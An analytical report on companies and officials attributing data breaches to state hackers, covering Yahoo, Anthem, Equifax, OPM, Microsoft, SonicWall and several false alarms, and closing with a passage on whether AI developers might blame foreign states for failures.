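Outsiders are sometimes wrong to doubt a company that blames a breach on state hackers. On 22 September 2016 the American internet company Yahoo announced that a "state-sponsored actor" had stolen details of about 500 million user accounts in late 2014. Yahoo (2016) told users that such intrusions had become "increasingly common across the technology industry", but the company named no country and published no evidence. Many security experts suspected that it was making an excuse. Six months later US prosecutors charged two Russian intelligence officers over the theft.

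### Yahoo's two years of silence

The doubts were reasonable at the time. Chase Cunningham of the security company A10 Networks told CIO Australia that anyone wanting to avoid blame would name a nation state "in a heartbeat", and that governments had no interest in Yahoo users' emails and passwords. Jeremiah Grossman, a former security officer at Yahoo, pointed out to IBTimes UK that someone was already selling Yahoo accounts online, which spies don't usually do. But Grossman also suggested that Yahoo might have suffered two breaches, and the company disclosed a separate theft from 2013 that December.

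The signs of crime had been misleading because, according to the charges, the same hacker was spying for a government and stealing for himself. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*, two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, used a criminal hacker, Alexsey Belan, whom American prosecutors had already charged twice. Belan allegedly copied at least part of Yahoo's user database and got into its account management tool. The group then forged cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in, and opened at least 6,500 accounts without a password. Some belonged to Russian journalists and to American and Russian officials. Belan also searched users' email for gift card and credit card numbers. An indictment is only an accusation, but a fourth defendant, Karim Baratov, who broke into accounts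 at other email providers for the officers, later pleaded guilty.

Yahoo's account was also misleading about when it learned of the theft. It said that "a recent investigation" had confirmed the theft, and reporters took this to mean that it had only just found out. But its security team had known since late 2014 that hackers associated with Russia were in its network, according to an SEC order that Altaba (2018), as Yahoo was by then called, published in a filing. By December 2014 the team had concluded that the hackers had taken data on at least 108 million users, and probably on every user. The head of security told senior managers and lawyers within days. Yahoo informed law enforcement and the 26 users whose email the hackers had read, but told nobody else for almost two years.

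In the meantime, Yahoo's reports to investors described a large breach as something that might happen. When the telecoms company Verizon was negotiating to buy Yahoo's main business in 2016, it asked about past breaches, and Yahoo listed four minor ones. Verizon later cut its price of $4.8 billion by $350 million. In April 2018 the SEC (2018) announced a $35 million penalty for misleading investors, which the company paid without admitting or denying the findings. Yahoo had been right about who attacked it, but this was no defense against the charge that it had hidden the attack.

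According to Yahoo's annual report for 2016, a committee of its board found no deliberate suppression but concluded that the company's lawyers had known enough in 2014 to investigate much further and had not done so. The general counsel resigned without a payoff, and the chief executive, Marissa Mayer, lost her bonus for the year. The delay probably also gave the hackers more time. Yahoo's outside experts found that intruders had used or taken forged cookies for about 32 million accounts in 2015 and 2016, and Yahoo linked some of this to the same attacker. Prosecutors say the hackers lost access to Yahoo's network only in September 2016, the month of the announcement. A foreign service's skill might explain the first theft, but not why the hackers still had access almost two years after Yahoo's own staff had noticed them.

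One critic, Michael Lipinski of the security firm Securonix, guessed that Yahoo wanted to be able to say its insurance would cover the damage. But the annual report says Yahoo had no cyber insurance. It therefore had no payout to lose by naming a state.

### Whether the label helped Anthem

The breach at the health insurer Anthem is a better test of whether blaming a state helps a company, because several authorities judged the same incident separately. In February 2014 someone at an Anthem subsidiary opened a phishing email. Over the next eleven months the attacker used at least 50 accounts, got into at least 90 systems and copied records on 78.8 million people from the company's main data warehouse.

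State insurance regulators hired CrowdStrike and the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal to examine the breach that Anthem announced in February 2015. In January 2017, the regulators published the results in their *Regulatory Settlement Agreement* (2016) with the company. CrowdStrike had identified the attacker with high confidence, but had only medium confidence that the attacker was working for a foreign government, which it did not name. It defined medium confidence as meaning that the information was credible but not reliable enough for a firmer judgement, or that it could be interpreted in different ways. The examiners mostly reviewed the work of Anthem and its contractor Mandiant rather than investigating the breach afresh.

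The regulators imposed no fine, citing Anthem's security before the breach, its quick response and the about $260 million it had already spent. None of these reasons concerned who the attacker was. In return for the lack of a fine, Anthem promised to spend at least $30 million more on security and an estimated $15 million on protecting children's credit records.

The attacker's identity may still have influenced the regulators. They had asked the examiners to identify the culprit, although they did not need to know this to assess Anthem's defences. California's insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, then said the medium-confidence finding was made "with a significant degree of confidence", according to Healthcare Innovation's *California Dept. of Insurance*. He added that insurers and regulators could not stop attacks by foreign governments on their own. These remarks from one of its own regulators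 gave Anthem a strong excuse for the breach. The Outline's *Hacked American businesses are using China as a scapegoat* used Anthem as its main example, but the finding it objected to came from examiners the regulators had hired.

Other authorities were less forgiving. In October 2018 the federal health department, HHS (2018), settled with Anthem for $16 million over possible violations of health privacy rules, almost three times its previous record. According to the department's announcement, reproduced by the blogger Dissent (2018) in *Anthem Pays OCR $16 Million in Record HIPAA Settlement*, investigators found that Anthem had never carried out a company-wide risk analysis, did not adequately review activity on its systems, had failed to respond to known or suspected security incidents, and had inadequate access controls. In 2020 Anthem paid another $39.5 million to more than 40 states and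 the District of Columbia, having already set up a $115 million fund to settle a class action, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *AG Grewal* (2020). The three settlements total $170.5 million.

Insurance examiners called Anthem's security reasonable and the health department found basic failures in it, probably because they were measuring different things. The examiners compared Anthem with companies of its size and type, and thought its deficiencies were not uncommon among them. The health department checked Anthem's security against the rules. A company can do as well as its competitors and still break the rules if its competitors break them too. The attacker's identity explains the two outcomes less well, because both sets of officials were judging the same attack.

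The examiners' finding may also have made a government's role in the breach seem more certain than it is. In May 2019 American prosecutors charged Fujie Wang, a Chinese national, and an unidentified accomplice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Member of Sophisticated China-Based Hacking Group Indicted for Series of Computer Intrusions* describes a group that operated in China but does not allege that the state directed it, as Rappler pointed out at the time. Prosecutors may have left out what they could not prove to a jury. Some evidence suggests a link to the state, including a rare hacking tool that, according to The Outline, intruders had also used against the US Office of Personnel Management. William Barr, then attorney general, listed the Anthem breach among China's data thefts in a February 2020 speech, *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, but offered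 no new evidence.

### Equifax, judged before anyone knew the attacker

Barr gave that speech to announce charges over the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which exposed personal data on nearly 150 million Americans. Officials had assessed Equifax's security long before they publicly identified the hackers, so the label could not have affected their judgement.

The hackers got into Equifax through a flaw in widely used web software that already had a fix. After a 14-month investigation, Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee called the breach "entirely preventable", according to the committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). Equifax had left the flaw open for 145 days. It also had not separated the parts of its network from each other or monitored important files for changes, according to IT World Canada's *Congress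 report*. The intrusion lasted 76 days, according to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018), so Equifax had about ten weeks to install the fix before the theft began.

In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal agencies and the states. Seven months later prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese army with hacking the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged* places them in a unit called the 54th Research Institute. Regulators did not reopen the settlement after the charges, and had no obvious reason to, because the missing update was just as easy to install whoever exploited it.

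The accused hackers seem to have been skilled. They allegedly sent their traffic through 34 servers in nearly 20 countries, hid it inside encrypted connections on Equifax's own network and deleted log files every day. This helps explain why investigators needed two years to identify them, but the hackers used these methods after they had already got in. Equifax could also have detected the encrypted traffic sooner. Congressional investigators found that the company's device for inspecting such traffic had been inactive for 19 months because a security certificate had expired. When staff replaced the certificate, they noticed the suspicious traffic almost immediately.

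Barr's speech shows how blaming a state can improve a company's image even when someone else makes the accusation. Barr thanked Equifax for its cooperation and lamented the theft of its "hard-earned intellectual property". Krebs on Security (2020) objected that this portrayed the company too sympathetically, although the site had argued for years that ordinary identity thieves were not responsible, because nobody had found the stolen data for sale. Equifax could have been careless even if a state stole the data.

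### The Office of Personnel Management

A public official made the excuse more openly. In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the US government's employment records, disclosed that hackers had stolen the files of 4.2 million current and former employees. It then discovered that background checks on 21.5 million people had also been stolen, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, drug use and foreign contacts. The director of national intelligence soon called China the leading suspect, and Barr also attributed the theft to China in his 2020 speech.

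On 23 June OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, told a Senate subcommittee that nobody at the agency was personally responsible. "If there is anyone to blame, it is the perpetrators," she said, describing them as well funded and aggressive.

OPM's inspector general had been reporting serious weaknesses in its information security since 2007. In November 2014 the auditors found that 11 major systems were running without a valid security authorisation, and recommended that the agency consider shutting them down. None of OPM's major applications required staff to log in with the government's identity card as well as a password. Archuleta kept the systems running because retirement payments and security clearances depended on them.

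The timing of the thefts complicates the case against Archuleta. The hackers had copied the background checks in the summer of 2014, so a shutdown that November would have been too late to protect those files, but it might have protected the personnel records, which they took in December. The more damaging episode began in March 2014, when OPM learned that an intruder was in its network. It watched that intruder for two months before forcing them out. By then a second intruder had come in with a contractor's stolen login, and OPM did not notice. A House committee's majority concluded in a 2016 report that OPM could have delayed, limited or perhaps prevented the theft if it had introduced basic required controls when it first learned of the danger. The committee's Democrats complained that the report contained too little about the contractors.

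In Archuleta's defense, she had been director only since late 2013, much of the equipment was very old, and the security tools she had ordered eventually exposed the intrusions. But these points concerned how quickly anyone could have repaired a neglected agency, and they would have applied equally if the hackers had been criminals rather than a state. She resigned on 10 July 2015, the day after OPM announced that the breach had affected 21.5 million people.

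Suspicion of China did not end the lawsuits either. A federal appeals court revived them in 2019, reasoning that a thief interested in espionage could still commit identity theft. The government and its contractor settled in 2022 for $63 million. The case weakens the argument that a company can play down the harm from a breach by saying the thieves were only spies.

### Microsoft's wrong explanation

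Microsoft correctly identified the attacker in the 2023 intrusion into its email service but was wrong about the cause. That July, it attributed the attack to a China-based group it calls Storm-0558, which had read email belonging to more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, investigated and agreed that the group was linked to the Chinese government.

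The attack depended on a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to create the digital passes that let users into their accounts. Anyone who has the key can create passes too. This key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it by March 2021. But the company stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused a large outage, and it never automated the process. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government accounts too.

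In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the group had obtained the key. It said that a system had crashed in April 2021 and that the automatic record of the crash had accidentally included the key. Staff had moved the record to a less protected network, where the hackers found it after taking over an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs showing the theft, but called this the most probable route.

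The board found that Microsoft had never located a crash record containing the key. In November 2023 the company told the board that its published explanation was inaccurate. It did not add a correction to its website until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it planned to issue one. The board finished its report about a week later.

At first, Microsoft's explanation looks like an honest error, or at worst an overconfident guess, since it was unflattering and described several of the company's own mistakes. But from November, Microsoft knew that customers were relying on an explanation it no longer believed. The explanation was also falsely reassuring, because Microsoft said it had fixed each of the faults in the crash story, and customers could assume that the hackers' route was closed. If nobody knows how the hackers got the key, they might be able to do it again.

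The board called the intrusion preventable and said that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Its strongest evidence is that Google, Amazon and Oracle had precautions that Microsoft lacked, such as replacing keys automatically or limiting what a stolen key could do. The board also traced Storm-0558 to the attackers who had broken into Google in 2009. Google rebuilt much of its security after that breach, so it is hard to argue that no company could have been expected to prepare for such an opponent.

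The State Department had detected the intrusion with an alert it had written for unusual access to its mailboxes. The alert worked because the department paid extra for more detailed logs, which organisations on cheaper plans did not have. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified.

### SonicWall's unnamed state

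SonicWall, an American maker of firewalls (devices that filter the traffic entering a network), attributed a breach to a state without publishing evidence that outsiders could check. On 17 September 2025 it announced that intruders had opened cloud backup files for fewer than 5% of its firewalls. Three weeks later it said the intruders had reached the files of every customer who used the backup service. The files describe how each customer has set up its network defences and include encrypted passwords.

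In early November SonicWall announced that Mandiant had finished its investigation and that a "state-sponsored threat actor" had taken the files through an interface designed for other software to use. It did not name a country or a hacking group, give a level of confidence, or release Mandiant's report. The attribution may well be correct. Mandiant often tracks state hackers and its reputation could suffer if a client misrepresented its findings, and a foreign intelligence service would have an obvious use for thousands of descriptions of other people's defences. These are reasons to trust SonicWall, but they don't give readers any evidence to examine.

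In September, the company had described the method as a series of brute-force attacks, in which intruders try one guess after another until something works. Limiting the number of guesses is one of the oldest defences. If the company's description was accurate, customers have good reason to ask why the guessing succeeded, whichever government was responsible.

Naming a state also helped SonicWall separate this breach from another problem. Akira, a ransomware gang, had been attacking SonicWall customers' firewalls for months, and the November announcement said those attacks were unrelated to the breach. In January 2026 Marquis, a company that sells software to American banks, told its customers that criminals had used data from SonicWall's backups to get past its firewall. SonicWall replied that it had seen no evidence of a connection. Criminals could have obtained the files after a state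 took them, or Marquis, which had its own reasons to blame a supplier, could be wrong.

### Can anyone keep a state out?

Marissa Mayer gave the best-known version of the defence these organisations share. She told the Senate in November 2017 that Yahoo had roughly doubled its security staff, employed hackers to attack its own systems and paid outsiders more than $2 million for reporting flaws (Mayer, 2017, *Prepared Statement of Marissa Mayer*). Russian agents had still got in, and she concluded that even the best-defended companies could fall victim to a state. She repeated a prosecutor's remark that such an attack is "not a fair fight".

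State hackers do have real advantages over the companies they attack. A government can pay a team to target one company for years, and the team can fail repeatedly with little consequence. It can collect zero-days, bribe an employee or break in through a supplier. It rarely has to fear arrest, as the FBI's deputy director conceded when announcing the Equifax charges. The company has to protect every server and login while running its business.

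The SolarWinds operation is the clearest example of an attack that careful victims could not have been expected to keep out. The hidden code arrived in a genuine, digitally signed update, so customers let it in by following the standard advice to install updates promptly. One of them was FireEye, a security firm that specialised in catching state hackers. FireEye was also the first to discover the operation, in December 2020, after its staff questioned why an employee's account had a second phone registered to it. It told the public within days. Its vigilance shortened the hackers' access to its own network and to those of the other victims.

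This suggests that blaming a state excuses the break-in much better than it excuses what follows. Anthem's attacker was in its systems for almost a year, and Yahoo's hackers still had access long after the security team had found them. Even if a state was bound to get in, the companies still controlled how much it could reach, how soon anyone would notice, and what they told their customers. Yahoo may deserve the benefit of the doubt on the break-in itself. Prosecutors allege that the hackers used Yahoo employees' accounts, but too little is public about how the hackers took over those accounts to say whether a careful company would have stopped them.

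Equifax could argue that the Chinese army would have found another way in if the company had fixed the flaw, and nobody can disprove that. State hackers don't use a zero-day when a public flaw will do, so a simple break-in doesn't show that they were incapable of a harder one. But a harder break-in would have taken longer and given Equifax more chances to notice. The possibility that it would have been hacked anyway does little to excuse a company that neglected a free update.

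Anthem has a stronger claim than Equifax, because its defences were at least as good as those of similar companies. But the health department's findings suggest that the industry's usual security practices fell short of what the law already required.

Mayer's argument that states cannot be kept out is weakest for organisations that had good reason to expect an attack by a foreign intelligence service. OPM held sensitive information about people with security clearances, and Microsoft ran the email of cabinet members. If such organisations cannot keep states out, they should plan for a breach by storing less data in one place and making sure that a single stolen key or password gives access to very little. Microsoft's competitors had taken some of these precautions, which suggests they were affordable at least for companies of that size. A small hospital or charity can do much less on its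 own, and Mayer's argument is often true for them.

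## How a claim spreads and who corrects it

Several groups usually handle a claim that a foreign state attacked an organisation before the public hears it. Lawyers influence what people write down, and hired investigators examine the logs. Officials, reporters and politicians may then repeat the conclusion. Any of them could stop a false claim, but each has other priorities.

### Lawyers and the reports nobody writes

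A company that suspects a breach often calls a lawyer first. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports that outside lawyers directed 49% of investigations by the security firm CrowdStrike in 2020. The main reason is legal privilege, which in the United States keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. It can also cover consultants who help a lawyer give advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared for an expected lawsuit. If the lawyer hires the investigators, the company may be able to withhold their findings from anyone who sues it.

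Hiring investigators through a law firm does not always keep their report confidential. After the bank Capital One lost data on 100 million customers in 2019, its law firm had Mandiant investigate and write a report. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been different if nobody had sued. Many lawyers concluded that it was safer not to produce a report.

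Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". When investigators do write one, lawyers often edit it. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want a report to call a server vulnerable.

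Lawyers were more willing to request a report when an attack had succeeded despite strong security. The written record therefore probably overrepresents attacks that would have beaten good defences, compared with those that succeeded through neglect. A company can announce that a state attacked it even if no document explains why the attack worked.

Lawyers gain by keeping damaging documents away from their clients' opponents. Some interviewees also suspected that specialist breach lawyers exaggerate the importance of privilege because it keeps them in charge. But lawyers also have a good reason to be cautious, because early theories are often wrong. One interviewee described a chief executive who immediately decided that the hackers had got in through the IT director's computer. Timestamps later showed that the intrusion had started before anyone compromised that computer. The same caution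 could stop a company from accusing a government too soon. The interviews did not cover attribution, and the researchers acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common a practice is.

The secrecy extends to people who might check the company's story. Lawyers frequently refuse to give regulators and police anything in writing, and insurers almost never receive investigators' written findings. One insurance broker said lawyers presented slides but would not let insurers photograph them. An insurer that suspects a state attack may therefore have little evidence besides the company's public statements, which makes a careless press release more useful to it.

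Courts have continued to narrow the protection. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) summarises advice from lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, who cite rulings from 2020 to 2023 and tell companies to assume that privilege will not cover their communications with investigators. These rulings help people who sue, but they also give lawyers more reason to avoid creating documents. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping the response to a breach confidential whether or not a lawyer runs it, but requiring the company to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis.

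### Investigators and their next client

Investigators depend for work on the lawyers who coordinate the response to an incident. One investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that the coordinating lawyer is "the most important client", and another said that upsetting the law firms could devastate an investigator's business. An investigator who sees a client blame a foreign state without evidence therefore has a commercial reason to keep quiet, as well as a duty of confidentiality.

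Security firms publish research on hackers partly to attract customers. *A tale of two cybers* (2020), by Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay, compares commercial firms' public reports with those of independent research centres. It finds that firms concentrate on advanced threats to prominent victims and neglect attacks on civil society groups, which cannot afford the firms' services. It concludes that commercial reporting serves as advertising as much as intelligence.

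This bias affects which attacks firms describe, but it isn't evidence that they name the wrong culprits. Still, readers who hear mostly about advanced state operations may readily believe that the latest breach was another one. Rich warns that a government could also set up security firms abroad to publish false attributions or dispute accurate ones.

### The Illinois water pump

A false claim of foreign hacking can also start when nobody needs an excuse. In June 2011 a contractor named Jim Mimlitz was on holiday in Russia when the Curran-Gardner water district, near Springfield, Illinois, phoned for help. Mimlitz logged into the district's control system to check some data and did not mention being abroad, according to Associated Press (2011). Five months later a pump failed, and a repairman who checked the logs found a Russian internet address next to Mimlitz's username.

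The district told a state agency, and on 10 November the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center sent out a report headed "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It said that someone using a Russian address had made the control system switch on and off until the pump burned out. According to Control Global's *Illinois Water Hack Causes Confusion* (2011), the repair company had "determined" that someone had hacked the system from Russia, although the evidence for this was one puzzling line in a log.

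The center meant the report as raw, preliminary information. But Joe Weiss, a consultant on the security of industrial control systems, blogged about it and passed it to reporters. The Washington Times (2011) reported that, if the center was right, this was the first cyberattack on US infrastructure by foreign hackers. The Department of Homeland Security said it had "no credible corroborated data" of a risk to infrastructure (KrebsOnSecurity, 2011). This caution so annoyed a hacker called Pr0f that he broke into the control system of a Texas water utility and posted screenshots to show how easy it was.

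The department's team for industrial systems, ICS-CERT, learned of the report only on 16 November. At the utility's request, it sent people to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect logs. A week later, ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) stated that neither the team nor the FBI had found any evidence of an intrusion or of malicious traffic from abroad. The pump had burned out, according to coverage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Hack Against SCADA System*. Mimlitz said a phone call would have cleared up the matter.

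The claim could spread without anyone lying. The center's job is to warn people early, and it would probably face more criticism for missing an attack than for raising a false alarm. Weiss had a professional interest in the weaknesses of control systems, and reporters had a story that might be a historic first. Each seems to have assumed that the previous person had checked the claim. Weiss later expressed shock that the center had issued the report without corroborating it, though Weiss had also spread it without corroboration.

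### Vermont, Oldsmar and the Pentagon's freezers

The error in Vermont started with a list of internet addresses and other traces that the federal government associated with Russian intelligence and published on 29 December 2016. The Burlington Electric Department checked its computers against the list, found a match on one laptop and reported it. On 30 December The Washington Post, citing officials, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid through a Vermont utility.

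Vermont's politicians reacted before anyone had established the facts. Governor Peter Shumlin called Vladimir Putin "one of the world's leading thugs" and accused him of trying to hack the grid. Senator Patrick Leahy warned of attempts to shut it down in the middle of winter. Both were Democrats, and many in their party were urging President-elect Donald Trump to take Russian hacking more seriously.

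The laptop was not connected to the grid's controls, as Burlington Electric said that evening. The Post corrected its story, and on 2 January it reported that the Russian government did not appear to have targeted the utility. An employee had checked a Yahoo email account, and the laptop had contacted an address that was on the government's list but also carried innocent traffic. The utility had done what the government asked and gained nothing from the claim.

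The correction took much longer in Oldsmar, Florida. On 5 February 2021 an operator at the city's water plant reported seeing the mouse cursor move by itself and raise the setting for lye, a caustic chemical used in water treatment, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator immediately reversed the change. Three days later the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced that a hacker had broken in, but said investigators did not know whether the intruder was in the United States or abroad. Senator Marco Rubio said the case should be treated as a matter of national security. CISA and the FBI then also described an intrusion in an advisory, and blamed poor passwords and an outdated operating system.

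In March 2023, former city manager Al Braithwaite told a conference that the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and that the employee had probably changed the setting by mistake. The FBI later confirmed only that it could not establish that there had been a targeted intrusion. User error is therefore the more likely explanation, but it remains unproven. Nobody in charge of the investigation had accused a foreign state, although talk of national security encouraged that suspicion.

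A similar case is still open. In late August 2026, freezers failed at six or more shops on US military bases within days of each other. *Pentagon Cyber Command Freezer Probe Explained* (Parry, 2026) reported on 29 October that the Pentagon was treating the failures as suspected cyberattacks, but that officials had not publicly established the cause or a culprit. Hours later, *Officials suspect Iran in series of cyberattacks on military base freezers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials suspected Iran but had not fully confirmed the link. The evidence seems better than in Illinois, because in one case someone appears to have altered the freezer controls overnight, and cyberattacks had recently disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets. But DiMolfetta's headline presents the cyberattacks as fact and only Iran's role as a suspicion.

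### What a government adds before it accuses a state

A government that formally accuses another state usually has intelligence that a private company lacks, and allies can check the accusation against their own evidence. Rich observes that official American attributions often identify individual hackers and military units.

Officials can take years to publicly accuse foreign hackers. They worry about revealing how they watch the hackers, and an early statement can interfere with prosecution, diplomacy or retaliation. They are often content to let private firms speak first. In the meantime, the victim's account may be the only detailed one.

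Officials can also pass the victim's story to the public. They can issue warning notices or give anonymous briefings without the evidence a formal accusation needs, as happened in the Illinois and Vermont cases. A minister or agency whose own system has failed can skip the checks altogether, as Nitin Raut did over the Mumbai blackout.

Even a careful government mostly investigates who carried out an attack, and it may accept the victim's account of why the attack succeeded. William Barr's sympathetic speech about Equifax suggests this.

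### When blaming pays

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) uses game theory to examine when a government should accuse an attacker. In the model, if the attacker is vulnerable to blame, an accusation harms it and the victim gains g. If the attacker isn't vulnerable, the victim loses C, for example because it looks powerless or provokes a reprisal. A victim that stays silent loses n, mainly through public criticism.

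Suppose the victim thinks there is a probability v that the attacker is vulnerable. Leaving out the damage from the attack, which is the same either way, an accusation is worth vg − (1 − v)C on average and silence is worth −n. Blaming therefore pays if

vg − (1 − v)C > −n

which gives

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

With invented values of g = 10, C = 20 and n = 5, the threshold is 15/30, or 0.5. If public anger raises n to 14, the threshold falls to 6/30, or 0.2, so a government under pressure will make an accusation that it would otherwise consider too risky.

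A victim that knows blame won't hurt its attacker should still accuse it if staying silent would do the victim more harm. In one analysis, this explains why the United States blamed Russia for the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work. By contrast, when Israel bombed a Syrian nuclear site, Syria initially said nothing, because accusing Israel without responding would have made Syria look weak.

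The model explicitly excludes victims who blame someone they know to be innocent. It also has no term for what an official gains by diverting attention from an internal failure. If that gain is b, the threshold becomes

v > (C − n − b) / (g + C)

With the original values and b = 10, it falls from 0.5 to 5/30, or about 0.17. An official who needs an excuse should therefore be willing to accuse on much weaker grounds than one who does not.

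Edwards and colleagues also show how an accident or a third party can break a peace between two states. A state that wrongly believes the other attacked it may blame the other, which may then have reason to actually attack. In principle, this could begin with a burned-out pump.

There seems to be no public record of a state retaliating against another over a hacking claim that later proved false. One close call came in February 1998, when intruders broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators soon traced the intrusions to two Californian teenagers and an Israeli accomplice. Governments rarely announce cyber retaliation, so the lack of known cases is only modest evidence that none have occurred.

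Unsupported claims of foreign hacking have had consequences for people at home. Nicolás Maduro blamed an American cyberattack for Venezuela's national blackout in March 2019, though many engineers attributed it to years of poor maintenance. The attorney general opened an investigation into the opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, over alleged sabotage.

### How eight claims were corrected

The table below shows the speed and cost of correction in eight cases. Some involved claims of an attack with no state named, and Microsoft's case involved a wrong explanation of a real state attack.

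| Case | Claim | Correction | Who corrected it | Penalty for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois water pump | 10 Nov 2011 | 23 Nov 2011 | ICS-CERT and the FBI | None known |
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 Aug 2014 | Oct 2014 (motive), Nov 2015 (culprits) | FBI, then prosecutors | None known |
| Vermont utility | 30 Dec 2016 | 2 Jan 2017 | The Washington Post | None known |
| FCC comment system | 8 May 2017 | 7 Aug 2018 | Inspector general | None; prosecutors declined to charge anyone |
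| Oldsmar water plant | 8 Feb 2021 | Mar 2023 | Former city manager, citing the FBI | None known |
| Mumbai blackout | 1 Mar 2021 | By 3 Mar 2021 | India's power minister | None known |
| Microsoft's stolen key | Sept 2023 | 12 Mar 2024 | Microsoft, after the Review Board pressed it | None known |
| Change Healthcare | 22 Feb 2024 | 28–29 Feb 2024 | UnitedHealth, after a Reuters report | None known; lawsuits over the breach continue |

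The quickest corrections came when someone other than the original source could examine the evidence and was willing to talk. For instance, federal investigators visited the Illinois utility, and India's central government had its own teams investigating in the Mumbai case. The FCC and Microsoft controlled most of the relevant records in their cases, and the corrections took 15 months and about six months, respectively. At Oldsmar, the FBI had investigated but published no finding. Eight cases are too few to prove much, and the table cannot include false claims that nobody has corrected.

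None of the eight is known to have led to a penalty for the claim itself. Penalties in comparable cases were for disclosing too little, such as the $35 million Yahoo paid for hiding its breach from investors. If this pattern is typical, someone who wrongly blames an attacker is more likely to be embarrassed than punished.

Inspectors general are well placed to expose a false claim by a public body, as the FCC's inspector general did. But a criminal referral can delay publication of their findings, and they have no authority over most private companies. Regulators can demand records from companies, but few have a reason to identify the attacker. Anthem's insurance regulators were an exception in trying to do so.

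Courts can force a company to hand over documents, including an investigator's report if a court rejects the company's claim of privilege. But many cases settle first, and judges may not need to decide who carried out the attack, as in Merck's dispute over NotPetya.

Journalists are often faster than any of these, and Wired was the first to report Mimlitz's holiday. But journalists cannot compel anyone to produce evidence, and they helped spread several of the claims that they or others later corrected.

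### The vacant Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest American equivalent to the investigators who examine plane crashes. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it completed three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the Lapsus$ hacking group and the 2023 intrusion at Microsoft. The Microsoft review showed the board's value because it examined both the attacker and the company's own errors.

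The Cyber Safety Review Board had serious limits. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that it could not compel companies to cooperate and that only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign it a case. Many members came from technology companies and often had to recuse themselves. Jeff Greene, a former member who helped design the board, wrote in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025) that its close ties to CISA were perhaps the designers' biggest mistake. Victims feared that anything they told CISA during an emergency would reach the board.

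In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members, who were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telecoms companies. A memo quoted by TechTarget cited the "misuse of resources" and invited members to reapply. The order that created the board was still in force in September 2025, but by late November 2026 the Department of Homeland Security had not announced any new members.

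That month Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency all had outages within six days. Officials and executives denied that these were attacks. Microsoft blamed a defect it had introduced in July, heavy traffic and reduced capacity, and the FAA's initial findings pointed to problems related to a router installation. These cases are evidence against the idea that organisations automatically blame foreign hackers. The explanations may well be accurate, but Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, called them self-serving and complained that no independent body could confirm or refute them. An organisation can also benefit from denying an attack, for instance if customers would otherwise fear for their data.

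Two bills would create a successor to the old board. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's proposal for a five-member board that could subpoena witnesses but would not assign legal fault. It would cover only attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, so it would only partly replace the old board. Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres's bill would set up a board within CISA to find the root causes of incidents, which could revive the worries about independence that Greene described. Both bills are in committee and will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

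## Whether AI developers have the same motive

Senator Markey's bill assumes that AI agents will attack important systems. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions on computers, such as running code or visiting websites, to complete a task. When an agent attacks someone, its developer has to explain why, and may find it easier to blame a foreign government. AI developers have most of the same reasons to do this as other companies, and a few of their own. But they also have excuses that a bank or a health insurer lacks, and some of these work better than blaming a state.

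### Failures a developer may have to explain

How much a developer could gain by blaming a hostile state depends on what went wrong. It could gain little by doing so after an outage. A flood of foreign traffic is a believable cause and could excuse poor planning, but customers mostly want the service back. In November 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said that traffic resembling a DDoS attack was causing outages. It named no country, although the attack was claimed by Anonymous Sudan, a group that some researchers suspected was a Russian front. American prosecutors later charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group. When ChatGPT failed for several hours in December 2024, OpenAI blamed its own change to a monitoring system.

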